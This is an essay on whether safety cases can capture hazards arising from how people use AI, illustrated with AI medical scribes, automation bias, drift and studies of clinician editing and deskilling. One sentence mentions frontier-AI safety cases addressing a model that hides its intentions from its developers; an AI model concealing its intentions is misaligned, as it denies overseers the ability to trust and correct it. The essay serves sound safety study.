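# Can safety cases capture the risks that arise from how people use AI?

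## What a safety case is, and what it is asked to do for AI

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write them, as do suppliers of military equipment. A regulator or customer reads the case before deciding whether the system may go into service. Over the past few years, engineers, AI companies and government institutes have proposed safety cases for AI, from hospital software that suggests treatments to the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

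Some of the harm an AI system can do depends on how people use it. Doctors may stop checking a tool's output because they have come to trust it, or because a busy clinic leaves them no time. This can happen even if the software works as well as it did when it was approved. It is fairly clear how to argue that a pipe will not burst, but much less clear how to argue that doctors will keep checking.

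### Claims, arguments and evidence

Most writers on safety cases quote a definition from military procurement. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a safety case is a structured argument that rests on evidence and gives readers "compelling, comprehensible and valid" grounds for believing that a system is safe in one particular application and environment. The Ministry adds that the case covers the system's whole life, and includes procedures and human resources as well as physical components. The staff who use a system therefore already fall within the scope of its safety case.

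A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the pump cannot deliver more than the prescribed dose". Evidence is whatever bears on the claim. The Ministry's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), allows evidence from historical records, analysis, test results and expert judgement. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave out. A folder of test reports without an argument is not yet a safety case, because the reader still has to work out why a pass in the laboratory should mean that a patient on a ward is safe. The document the regulator receives is the safety case report, which summarises the safety case's argument and evidence at a particular stage.

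*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes safety case arguments as mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim more probable but not certain. Hawkins traces their form to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s model of argument included rebuttals, the circumstances in which a claim would fail. The Ministry of Defence uses the related idea of counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim, and requires contractors to do engineering work capable of detecting it.

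### A small argument about a pump

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association. Hawkins uses GSN to argue about a pump that gives a patient controlled doses of insulin, and a simplified version of that argument has only five nodes.

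The top node, drawn as a rectangle, is the goal "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". "Goal" is the GSN word for a claim. A context node next to the goal defines its terms, and Hawkins defines "routine use" by pointing to the user's guide in the treatment guidelines. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram below the goal, explains how the goal breaks into smaller ones. Here the strategy is to take the pump's known hazards one at a time. Hawkins lists three (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, infection), and each gets its own goal. The five-node version keeps only the goal about low blood sugar, which is that the pump's makers have reduced this risk as far as they reasonably can. The bottom node, drawn as a circle, is a solution, which in GSN means a reference to a piece of evidence. For this goal it might be a report of tests in which the pump stopped at its dose limit.

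Lines with solid arrowheads show which nodes support which, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach context. The diagram must not contain loops, so no goal can support itself.

GSN has two more elements, both ovals. A justification, marked J, gives the author's reason for choosing a claim or strategy. An assumption, marked A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and it is probably the element that most needs checking. In SCSC's example, the author attaches the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified" to a strategy of eliminating all hazards. If that assumption is false, the pump can still hurt somebody even if every goal below the strategy is true.

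Context nodes also limit what the conclusion at the top of the diagram covers. If a nurse sets the pump in a quicker way than the one in the user's guide, that is no longer "routine use" as Hawkins's context node defines it, so the conclusion does not cover that nurse's patients, however good the tests were.

SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true. The notation helps a sceptical reader identify the specific part they disbelieve.

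### Hazard, risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

Safety engineers use several everyday words in narrow senses. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the definitions in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives water on a staircase as an example of a hazard. Someone slipping on the water would be the hazardous event. The risk is low on a back stair that nobody uses and much higher outside a school hall.

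The Ministry of Defence defines a hazard more broadly, as an "item, event, activity, or situation" with the potential to cause harm. An understaffed night shift is a situation, so it could count as a hazard under this definition.

Engineers record each hazard they find in a running hazard log, along with its causes, the controls on it and the risk that remains. They first try to eliminate the hazard, but often cannot because it comes from what the system is meant to do. An insulin pump, for example, treats diabetes by delivering insulin, which can also cause low blood sugar. In such cases, they make the harm less likely or less severe with controls such as a dose limit or an alarm. The risk left after that is called the residual risk. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant, where some chance of a radiological spill remains for as long as the plant runs. The person with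 authority over the risk, called the risk owner or duty-holder, must decide whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

British law's test for that decision is whether the duty-holder has reduced the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE takes the meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. The duty-holder weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may stop only where the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, since a precaution can be compulsory even when its burden outweighs its benefit. In HSE's extreme examples, spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to spare five workers bruised knees, but obviously not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

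Under ALARP, HSE accepts that some harm will still occur even where a company has done everything the law requires. Inspectors usually judge compliance by comparing the company's measures with established good practice. A new technology may have no established good practice, in which case the company has to reason from first principles. Many uses of AI are in that position. For these uses, if the remedy for a hazard is to give staff more time to check, the sacrifice to be weighed against the reduction in risk is the same time that the employer bought the tool to save.

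### From rules to arguments

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear site licences still require the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors. ONR expects the case to cover safety culture, staffing levels and training as well as the plant. It also expects the people who will use the case to help prepare it, so that it reflects how the site actually operates.

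Most other British safety law of the period was prescriptive, meaning the state wrote detailed rules for companies to follow. A government committee under Lord Robens reviewed the results in the early 1970s and found "too much law of the wrong type", with nearly 500 statutory instruments on top of the main statutes, according to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*. Under the factory and office legislation, new regulations had recently taken an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and one had taken fifteen.

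The alternative is goal-based regulation, in which the regulator sets an objective and the company uses a safety case to show how it meets that objective. Habli and colleagues give the usual rationale, which is that developers and operators know best how to reach the goal, especially in industries that change faster than anyone can rewrite the rules.

The method spread offshore because of the disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. Barrell wrote *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) as head of HSE's new Offshore Safety Division. It says each installation's safety case would have to show that the operator had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and reduced them (or had firm plans to reduce them) to the lowest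 level reasonably practicable. This went further than the 1984 rules for chemical plants on land, which only required companies to supply information, because offshore companies had to make a case that HSE would accept.

Following Cullen, Barrell also argued that operators should write the safety case themselves, because only they can put effective safety management in place on their own installations, and because preparing the case would teach them about their own risks. Helping the regulator oversee them was a secondary purpose. This reasoning is reasonable, but it means that the operator making the argument also has the most to gain from its conclusion.

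Other sectors followed. The railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how, in January 2005, the Ministry of Defence stopped mandating specific processes and began to ask suppliers for explicit safety arguments. Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, concede that industries have adopted them because they look sensible, not because there is conclusive evidence that they are useful. Having a safety case does not guarantee safety. The RAF had one for the Nimrod, but one of these aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with all 14 people on board (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

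### Who wants safety cases for AI

Safety engineers have been working on AI in particular settings, mainly healthcare, cars and aviation. Habli and colleagues discuss a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One hazard is that it might recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Their safety case would cover the model as well as the equipment, the procedures and the clinicians who oversee it. They point out that oversight can fail for social reasons, for example when staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the machine.

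Safety cases are fairly new to hospitals. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2018) reviewed how six British industries use them in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* They thought healthcare organisations might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than as a regulatory tool for demonstrating that safety was acceptable.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and the government bodies that study them have also taken an interest in safety cases. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included them in their safety frameworks. These proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or one that hides its intentions from its developers. They usually don't address a particular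 workplace, even though a safety case is defined as covering a given application in a given environment. The same models are also used in workplaces, where a clinician or a clerk has to decide how far to trust them.

### Four questions in one

Whether a safety case can capture a hazard that comes from people is more than one question, and the answers could well differ. For example, an AI medical scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor is meant to read, correct and sign. The doctors in a practice might read every line in the first month and hardly glance at the screen by the sixth.

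1. Can anyone write the hazard down? Somebody has to turn "the doctors stop checking" into claims that evidence could support or undermine. The easy course is to enter "the doctor checks every note" as an assumption and move on.
2. Can anyone find it in time? Before launch no doctor has had six months to get used to the scribe, so the behaviour that matters does not exist yet.
3. Will the authors look for it honestly? The company that sells the scribe and the practice that has paid for it both want the argument to succeed, and they are the likeliest people to write it.
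4. Will the argument stay true in use? An accurate account of how doctors worked in the first month may be a poor account of how they work in the sixth, even if nobody has changed a line of the software.

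## How hazards arise from use rather than malfunction

Once the doctors in that practice stop reading their notes, they catch fewer of the scribe's occasional mistakes, so patients are in more danger even though an engineer inspecting the software would find no fault in it.

This is a sociotechnical hazard, one that arises from the interaction of people, tasks, organisation and technology. It can arise without any component failing. Engineers use "fail" narrowly. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, judged against that component's requirements. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout of a scribe, describes the output as a draft for the clinician "to review, edit, and sign". A scribe that occasionally gets a word wrong may well meet its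 requirements, since the design relies on the clinician to correct the draft.

### Malfunction, misuse and ordinary mistakes

An AI scribe can harm patients through malfunction, deliberate misuse, one-off human error or the way doctors routinely use it. It malfunctions if the app crashes during an appointment and loses the recording. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) quotes a clinician who lost several visits this way. A doctor deliberately misuses the scribe by telling it to add an examination that never took place, so that the practice can bill for it. A doctor who normally reads every note makes a one-off error by taking a phone call halfway through one and signing it without reading the rest. The hazard is sociotechnical when most of the doctors skim most of the notes because the drafts are usually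 right and the next patient is waiting.

A rough way to tell these cases apart is to imagine replacing the doctor with an equally busy but honest and careful colleague. The fraud would stop, and the interrupted note, which was bad luck, probably wouldn't happen again. The skimming would return within a few months, because the colleague would have the same short appointments and the same usually accurate drafts. But interrupted notes are no longer bad luck if the phone rings through every clinic because the practice has cut its reception staff.

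### What "emergent" means

Safety engineers often call such hazards emergent, meaning that they arise from the interaction between components and don't belong to any component alone. Leveson's example of an emergent property is the shape of an apple, which can eventually be explained by the apple's cells but has no meaning for a single cell. Leveson considers safety emergent because examining one valve can't show whether a chemical plant is acceptably safe.

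The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and software both met their requirements. When the legs unfolded during descent, their sensors produced some spurious signals, which was normal. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. Similarly, the scribe creates a hazard only when its draft is wrong and nobody reads and corrects it.

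The hazard can still be predicted. Anyone who knew how often drafts contain a serious error, and how often doctors skim them, could estimate how many errors would get through. "Emergent" refers to where a property lies, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

Some writers don't separate the two ideas. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving, define a complex system as one with emergent behaviours that nobody would predict from knowing only the parts and their interactions. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, go further and call an outcome emergent when nobody can explain it by breaking the system into parts and tracing causes. The outcome may have depended on temporary conditions, such as a nurse's headache or a quarrel between two departments that day. They also hold that clinical work has no natural components. If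 they are right, an argument that divides "patients are safe" into smaller claims, as the insulin pump argument did, has a problem at its first step.

That serious charge fits a freak accident better than a habit that a whole practice develops for easily identified reasons. Leveson's sense of the word is more useful for a safety case because it leaves open whether its authors could have foreseen the hazard.

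### How checking wears away

User adaptation is change over time in how people use, check and rely on a system. The best-known kind begins when a system works well. A doctor reads an AI scribe's first few dozen draft notes closely, finds little wrong and starts to trust them. Careful reading of a correct note has no visible reward, so the doctor reads faster, and then reads only the treatment plan at the end. Some weeks later the scribe leaves out an allergy and nobody notices. The missed error doesn't reduce the doctor's trust, and because the doctor now finds fewer mistakes, they may conclude that the scribe has improved.

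Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring the related problem of complacency, defines it as monitoring an automated system too little, so that performance suffers. The research it reviews suggests that complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

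According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, which is about pilots, several studies show that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours while they wait for rare, unpredictable events, so laziness is a poor explanation for missed errors. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. A family doctor's late afternoon fits these conditions. Language models may add to the problem. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent recommendation saves the reader the effort of thinking up an alternative, which makes uncritical acceptance more likely. An AI scribe's mistakes are also written as fluently as the rest of the note.

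Trust does not always rise, however. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites studies in which people underestimated how reliable an imperfect aid was, possibly because they had expected it to be flawless. A doctor who finds an invented symptom in the first week might reread everything for months, or stop using the scribe. Reliability therefore only tends to lead to missed errors, and the strength of that tendency has to be measured in each workplace.

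Workflow pressure, meaning demands of time, staffing or output that shape how people use a system, can reduce checking even among doctors who distrust the scribe. If the scribe saves each doctor an hour a day, the practice can leave some of that hour for reading drafts or fill it with appointments. The Cleveland Clinic account lists increased revenue among the benefits that early studies of scribes have found, which gives practices a reason to add appointments. Once a manager has filled the hour, a doctor who reads every note properly will run late.

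Some clinicians have described this happening on Reddit. Atiku and colleagues analysed 2,267 passages from 952 posts and comments written between 2023 and 2025 in forums for clinicians. One contributor said that a model which puts productivity first discourages proofreading. Another said that every note needs careful review but does not always get it. Others said they still read every note. The researchers did not verify any of these accounts, and people with unusually good or bad experiences are probably the most likely to post. The posts are decent evidence that the pressure exists, but they provide little evidence of how common it is.

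Skills can fade as well. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes people who over-rely on automation and are then unprepared when control returns to them. A doctor who relies on a scribe may be unprepared when the system goes down, and may also become worse at checking its drafts. The doctor has to remember a patient's passing mention of chest pain to notice that a draft omits it, and doctors who no longer write notes may get less practice at remembering consultations. A trainee who has always had a scribe may never have learned to do this.

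Workarounds change the system differently, by altering what the tool does. Contributors in the Reddit study copy notes into the patient record piece by piece because their scribe has no direct connection to it. One goes back to the office after the consultation, dictates a rough note and has the scribe organise it, instead of using the scribe to record the consultation. A test of how well the scribe follows a conversation between two people is weak evidence of how well it tidies up one doctor's recollection. Workarounds spread because they work, and a new colleague learns them in the first week as the normal way to use the tool. After a while, few people in the building use the tool in the way the safety case describes as "routine use".

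### Drift towards the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) explained why these changes tend to go one way instead of cancelling out, as they could if some doctors checked more and others less. In his model, a workplace is a space of possible ways to do the job, with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the business fails financially; beyond the second, the workload is more than the staff will accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

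Inside the space, people have a lot of freedom because no instruction settles every detail, and their methods vary from day to day. Rasmussen compares this variation to the random motion of gas molecules. On its own, it would have no consistent direction, but staff soon discover which methods take less effort, and managers press for methods that cost less. Both pressures push practice away from the workload and financial boundaries, and so towards the boundary of safe work. The result is drift, a gradual movement towards less safe practice in which each step seems reasonable.

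People notice when they approach the other two boundaries, because the accounts go into the red or the doctors are still at their desks at nine in the evening, but they may not notice when they approach the limit of safe work. Rasmussen argues that this is because designers protect hazardous systems with several defences, so a lapse in one usually has no visible effect. A doctor may skim a note because the pharmacist will query an odd dose, while the pharmacist assumes that the doctor has read the note, and each is safe only as long as the other keeps checking.

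The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people by Leveson's count. In her account, the crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer was supposed to stay on deck until they were shut, but had gone to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule, as was common practice. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light to show their position. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed safely to Zeebrugge with its doors open.

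Drift is a persuasive account of accidents like this, but most of Rasmussen's evidence comes from analysing accidents after they happened, such as Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. Nobody holds a public inquiry into a company that cut the same corners for thirty years without an accident, or one that noticed and stopped. The model also predicts that work will drift towards the boundary of safe operation, but not how fast. Rasmussen conceded that finding this boundary was still a research problem for loosely structured work, and work in a doctors' surgery is loosely structured.

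Even so, the model gives reasons to doubt two popular remedies. One is to widen the safety margin, which people may then use up. Rasmussen cites studies in which drivers adapted to anti-lock brakes in ways that offset the benefit, and doctors might similarly respond to a more accurate scribe by signing notes faster. The other is to remind people to be careful. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns worked only while they continuously countered the pressures of the job, so an email telling doctors to read every note would probably work only briefly.

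### Why nobody raises the alarm

Rasmussen's model does not explain why competent people can watch practice deteriorate without objecting. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this at NASA after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. She described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept departures from a standard one at a time until those departures become the new standard.

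The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the process for the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank struck the wing. The original design did not allow for foam strikes, so the first one violated the specification. Engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it, and carried on flying. With that precedent set, they treated further strikes as evidence that the design was behaving as predicted, and each safe return widened the range of damage they considered normal. The Board compares this body of experience to "an elastic waistband". In October 2002, three months before *Columbia*'s last flight, an unusually large piece of foam hit one of the boosters on another flight, and managers gave the incident a lower status than earlier strikes of its type.

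Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that everyone at the agency knew about the foam, and had known about the eroding rubber seals that destroyed *Challenger*. Senior reviewers relied on the project teams' analysis, so they ratified the teams' conclusions. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, although nobody had hidden anything. Schedules and budgets also discouraged anyone from stopping flights to study a problem the shuttle seemed to be surviving.

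If the AI scribe leaves out an allergy in the first month, the medical practice might hold a meeting. Because the pharmacist caught the omission, the partners conclude that their safeguards work. By the fifth month, they routinely tell new staff that the scribe sometimes leaves out allergies.

Vaughan largely wrote the Board's chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so it does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory. NASA also differs from a practice whose doctors do not read the notes, because it inspected its shuttles after each flight and recorded the damage. The practice has no comparable record of errors, so skimming is more likely to become normal there than the errors are.

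### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

A safety case usually starts from a description of the job. Work-as-imagined is how designers and managers think people do a task, and work-as-done is how people actually do it. For the scribe, work-as-imagined has the clinician review, edit and sign.

Some gap between written instructions and actual work is unavoidable. Rasmussen points out that whoever writes an instruction tends to think about one task in isolation, while the person following it has several to manage at once. This is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. Hollnagel and colleagues make the same point about emergency departments, where staff would have almost no time left to treat anyone if they read all fifty or more pages of a headache guideline for every patient with a headache.

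They conclude that the gap between work as imagined and work as done is not a hazard in itself. People's adjustments usually make work go right, and sometimes make it go wrong. A doctor who skims the patient's social history but reads every drug and dose twice is breaking the procedure, but may catch more of the errors that matter than a colleague who reads the whole note at one speed. An article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary criticises the habit of comparing imagined work with actual work while assuming that the imagined version is correct.

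Hollnagel and colleagues regard adaptation as a resource, while Rasmussen regards it as the source of drift towards accidents. The same shortcut can be both. The doctor taking it and the person writing the safety case may be unable to tell at the time whether it is a sensible adjustment or a step towards an accident.

### Three classes of hazard

What a safety case can do about a hazard of this sort depends on how much its authors know, and there are three classes.

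1. **Known in kind and measurable.** The authors can describe the hazard and collect data on its size. In a practice that already has a scribe, doctors signing notes unread belongs here, since the record system could log how long each note stays open before signature.
2. **Known in kind but of unknown size.** The authors can describe the hazard, but nobody can yet say how large it is. The effect of five years with a scribe on a doctor's own note-taking is an example.
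3. **Not yet conceived.** Nobody working on the safety case has thought of it.

Burton and McDermid divide uncertainty in much the same way. Statistical uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities. Scenario uncertainty covers plausible situations for which there are no statistics. Ontological uncertainty is ignorance that people do not know they have, and they think resolving it takes measures from outside the system. Their categories describe gaps in knowledge about a system, whereas the three classes sort hazards by what the people writing a particular safety case know at a particular date, so a hazard can change class. For example, before launch they can foresee skimming in the sixth month but not how much of it there will be. Seven months later, they can measure it.

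Some hazards are harder to classify as known in kind or not yet conceived. Suppose managers start using the scribe's transcripts to score how doctors talk to patients, a purpose nobody had in mind when the practice bought it. Doctors begin to choose their words for the recording, or switch it off for difficult conversations, and the notes get worse. A sensible rule is that a hazard is known in kind only if its description is specific enough for somebody to choose a control or a measurement. "Staff may use the scribe for other purposes" is too vague. If it counted, so would "something may go wrong", and no hazard would ever be classed as not yet conceived. "Managers appraise doctors from the transcripts" is specific enough, because the practice could deny managers access, but the hazard is not yet conceived until someone thinks of that use.

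A measurement of how many errors users catch can also become outdated when the software changes. One contributor to the Reddit study complained that the scribe confused "he" and "she", so the whole note needed checking. Suppose an update fixes obvious mistakes like these but leaves the subtle ones. The practice's old figure for how many errors its doctors catch was based on a different mix of errors, and the doctors no longer see the obvious mistakes that prompted them to slow down. The practice would again not know the size of the hazard, even though the software had improved.

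### Is "emergent" an excuse?

A hazard is sometimes called "emergent" or "not yet conceived" only because nobody thought hard enough about it. Researchers have studied complacency around automation for decades, so a supplier who failed to think of it in 2026 has not read the research. The supplier may not have known about the hazard, but this is no defence if a literature search or a week of watching doctors work would have revealed it.

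These theories do not excuse the accidents they explain. Vaughan calls the two shuttle accidents unforeseen, but says NASA might have prevented both because their origins were "patterned and systemic". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board calls them "failures of foresight" and insists that individuals remain accountable. Leveson argues that the migration towards higher risk is predictable, and that organisations can design against it or detect it during operation. A hazard that grows out of ordinary incentives should, if anything, be easier to anticipate than a random breakdown.

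The sceptic's argument about timing is weaker. The Board rejected a comparison between the shuttle launches and Russian roulette because it makes sense only in hindsight. Engineers at the time saw a damaged flight followed by several good ones. Similarly, a practice can know that checking tends to decline without knowing whether this month's skimming has gone too far. It is reasonable to expect a safety case to identify the decline before launch and state what evidence would show that it had become dangerous.

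## Evidence that people change how they work around AI

Researchers have begun to measure whether people check less, lose skills or take on more work once they have an AI tool. Some count behaviour, such as how many words of a draft a doctor changes, and others count errors, such as a missed growth or a wrong diagnosis. None of the studies below measured harm, which is what a safety case is about, so anyone writing one has to argue for the link between errors and injured patients.

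### Following bad advice

The most direct evidence of automation bias comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other group's suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

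Because assignment was random, the advice very likely caused the difference. The result also suggests that a training course may not be enough to control automation bias, since these doctors had taken one and were free to ignore the tool.

However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the control group rather than because wrong ones misled the other doctors. The trial counted errors on invented patients, so no one could be harmed. It also tested each doctor on only a handful of cases, so it can't show whether the bias grows as people get used to a tool.

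A doctor checking a scribe's draft has just been in the room with the patient, which puts them in a somewhat better position than the doctors in the trial. The trial's result therefore probably applies better to a tool that suggests diagnoses than to one that writes up conversations.

### Losing skills

The best-known study of skill loss is about colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and hospitals track how often each doctor finds at least one. AI systems can now highlight suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues asked what happens to doctors' detection rates without AI once they are used to this help.

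*AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, by Reiss, describes a study of four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres began using AI routinely in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers looked only at the colonoscopies done without AI, more than 1,400 of them, and compared the three months before the change with the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for this drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so after the change doctors may have missed an adenoma in as few as one extra patient in sixty or as many as one in ten.

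Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise, and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. The study cannot confirm this because it compared two periods, and anything else that changed at the centres that winter could have affected the figures. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, treats that study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the AI over time.

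Missed adenomas have a fairly clear route to harm, so this study is more useful for a safety case than most. But it measured how doctors perform without the AI, which is comparable to working on a day when an AI scribe is down. It does not show that doctors get worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is the larger worry with a scribe.

### What editing reveals about checking

AI scribes are easier to study than most AI tools because the software stores both the draft and the signed note, so researchers can count the words that changed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports such a count from the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors who had volunteered for a pilot used a scribe to help write 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts for errors. Nineteen of these (5.3%) contained a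 mistake that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not planned.

The vendor could supply editing figures for only 960 notes. In the median note, the doctor had changed 9% of the words, and in 14.9% of notes the doctor had changed nothing. Doctors varied widely, with one changing 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%. A safety case that describes how "the clinician" reviews a draft therefore averages over people who seem to review drafts in quite different ways.

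How much a doctor edits a draft note is an imperfect measure of how carefully they checked it. They may leave a draft unedited because they read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or edit it heavily for reasons other than fixing mistakes. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at another Californian health system about why they edit. Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 26 wanted the note to look professional or be quicker to read.

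Doctors can also edit a good deal without improving a note much. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a simulation in which an AI system interviewed actors playing patients and drafted notes for a supervising doctor to approve. The doctors edited often, and many of their edits shortened the text. Independent evaluators who compared the edited and unedited versions found no statistically significant improvement in quality of care, including diagnoses and treatment plans. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, doctors added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted a median of zero. Additions like these can repair omissions but can't remove a symptom the AI invented.

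Checking can still help. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If a modern scribe's drafts are much better than that to begin with, each hour of reading will catch fewer errors, and people tend to stop reading when they catch few errors. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

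### Do doctors edit less as time passes?

All these figures describe a single point in time, but the hazard is a change over months. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) followed scribe users for longer, using data on 1,868 doctors in an American hospital network that introduced a scribe called Abridge in stages between May 2024 and November 2025. More than half of the doctors tried it within a month of getting access, and nearly all did within fourteen months.

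Aslim and colleagues report two results on how much doctors edited the scribe's text, and the two do not fit together well. Their charts show doctors accepting about 80 to 90% of the text unaltered from the start, with little change afterwards. But in an appendix regression that compares each doctor's later months with their first, acceptance rises by 4.0 percentage points after two to five months and by 10.8 points after six to twelve. Aslim and colleagues favour the second result and describe a pattern of "deepening reliance".

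The flat line is more believable than the 10.8-point rise. For primary care doctors alone, the same regression gives a rise of 30.5 points. Those doctors were already accepting 80 to 85% of the text soon after they got the scribe, so a rise of that size would take them past 100%. This probably happens because the regression includes months before the doctors had access, when the researchers recorded acceptance as zero. Whatever the cause, the 10.8-point figure is too unreliable to use in a safety case as the rate at which checking declines.

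These data do not show the steady decline in editing that the theory of complacency predicts, but they don't rule out a decline in checking. Acceptance was high from the first month, which left little room for it to rise. The acceptance figure also covers only the drafts that doctors kept, and on average they kept a draft in 29% of sessions. A doctor might also go on rephrasing the same tenth of every note for a year while no longer comparing the rest with what the patient said. Aslim and colleagues measured behaviour but did not count the errors that reached the record.

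*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of emergency departments, also found no sign that doctors hurried when they used an AI scribe. It compared notes that 164 clinicians wrote with and without the scribe. Their median active editing time was 19.2 minutes with it and 18.4 without, not a significant difference. Since most of the time spent on a conventional note goes into writing it, these clinicians seem to have used the minutes they saved on typing to work on the draft. It is unknown how many of those minutes they spent looking for mistakes.

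### Where the saved time goes

The evidence about workflow pressure is stronger. In the hospital network that Aslim and colleagues studied, doctors spent much less time writing notes once they had the scribe, and they used some of the saved time to see more patients. Each doctor saw five or six more patients a month and took on about three more complex cases. Their output rose by about 21% in the units that American health systems use to measure doctors' work. Those units usually determine a doctor's bonus as well, so doctors had a financial reason to see more patients without being told to.

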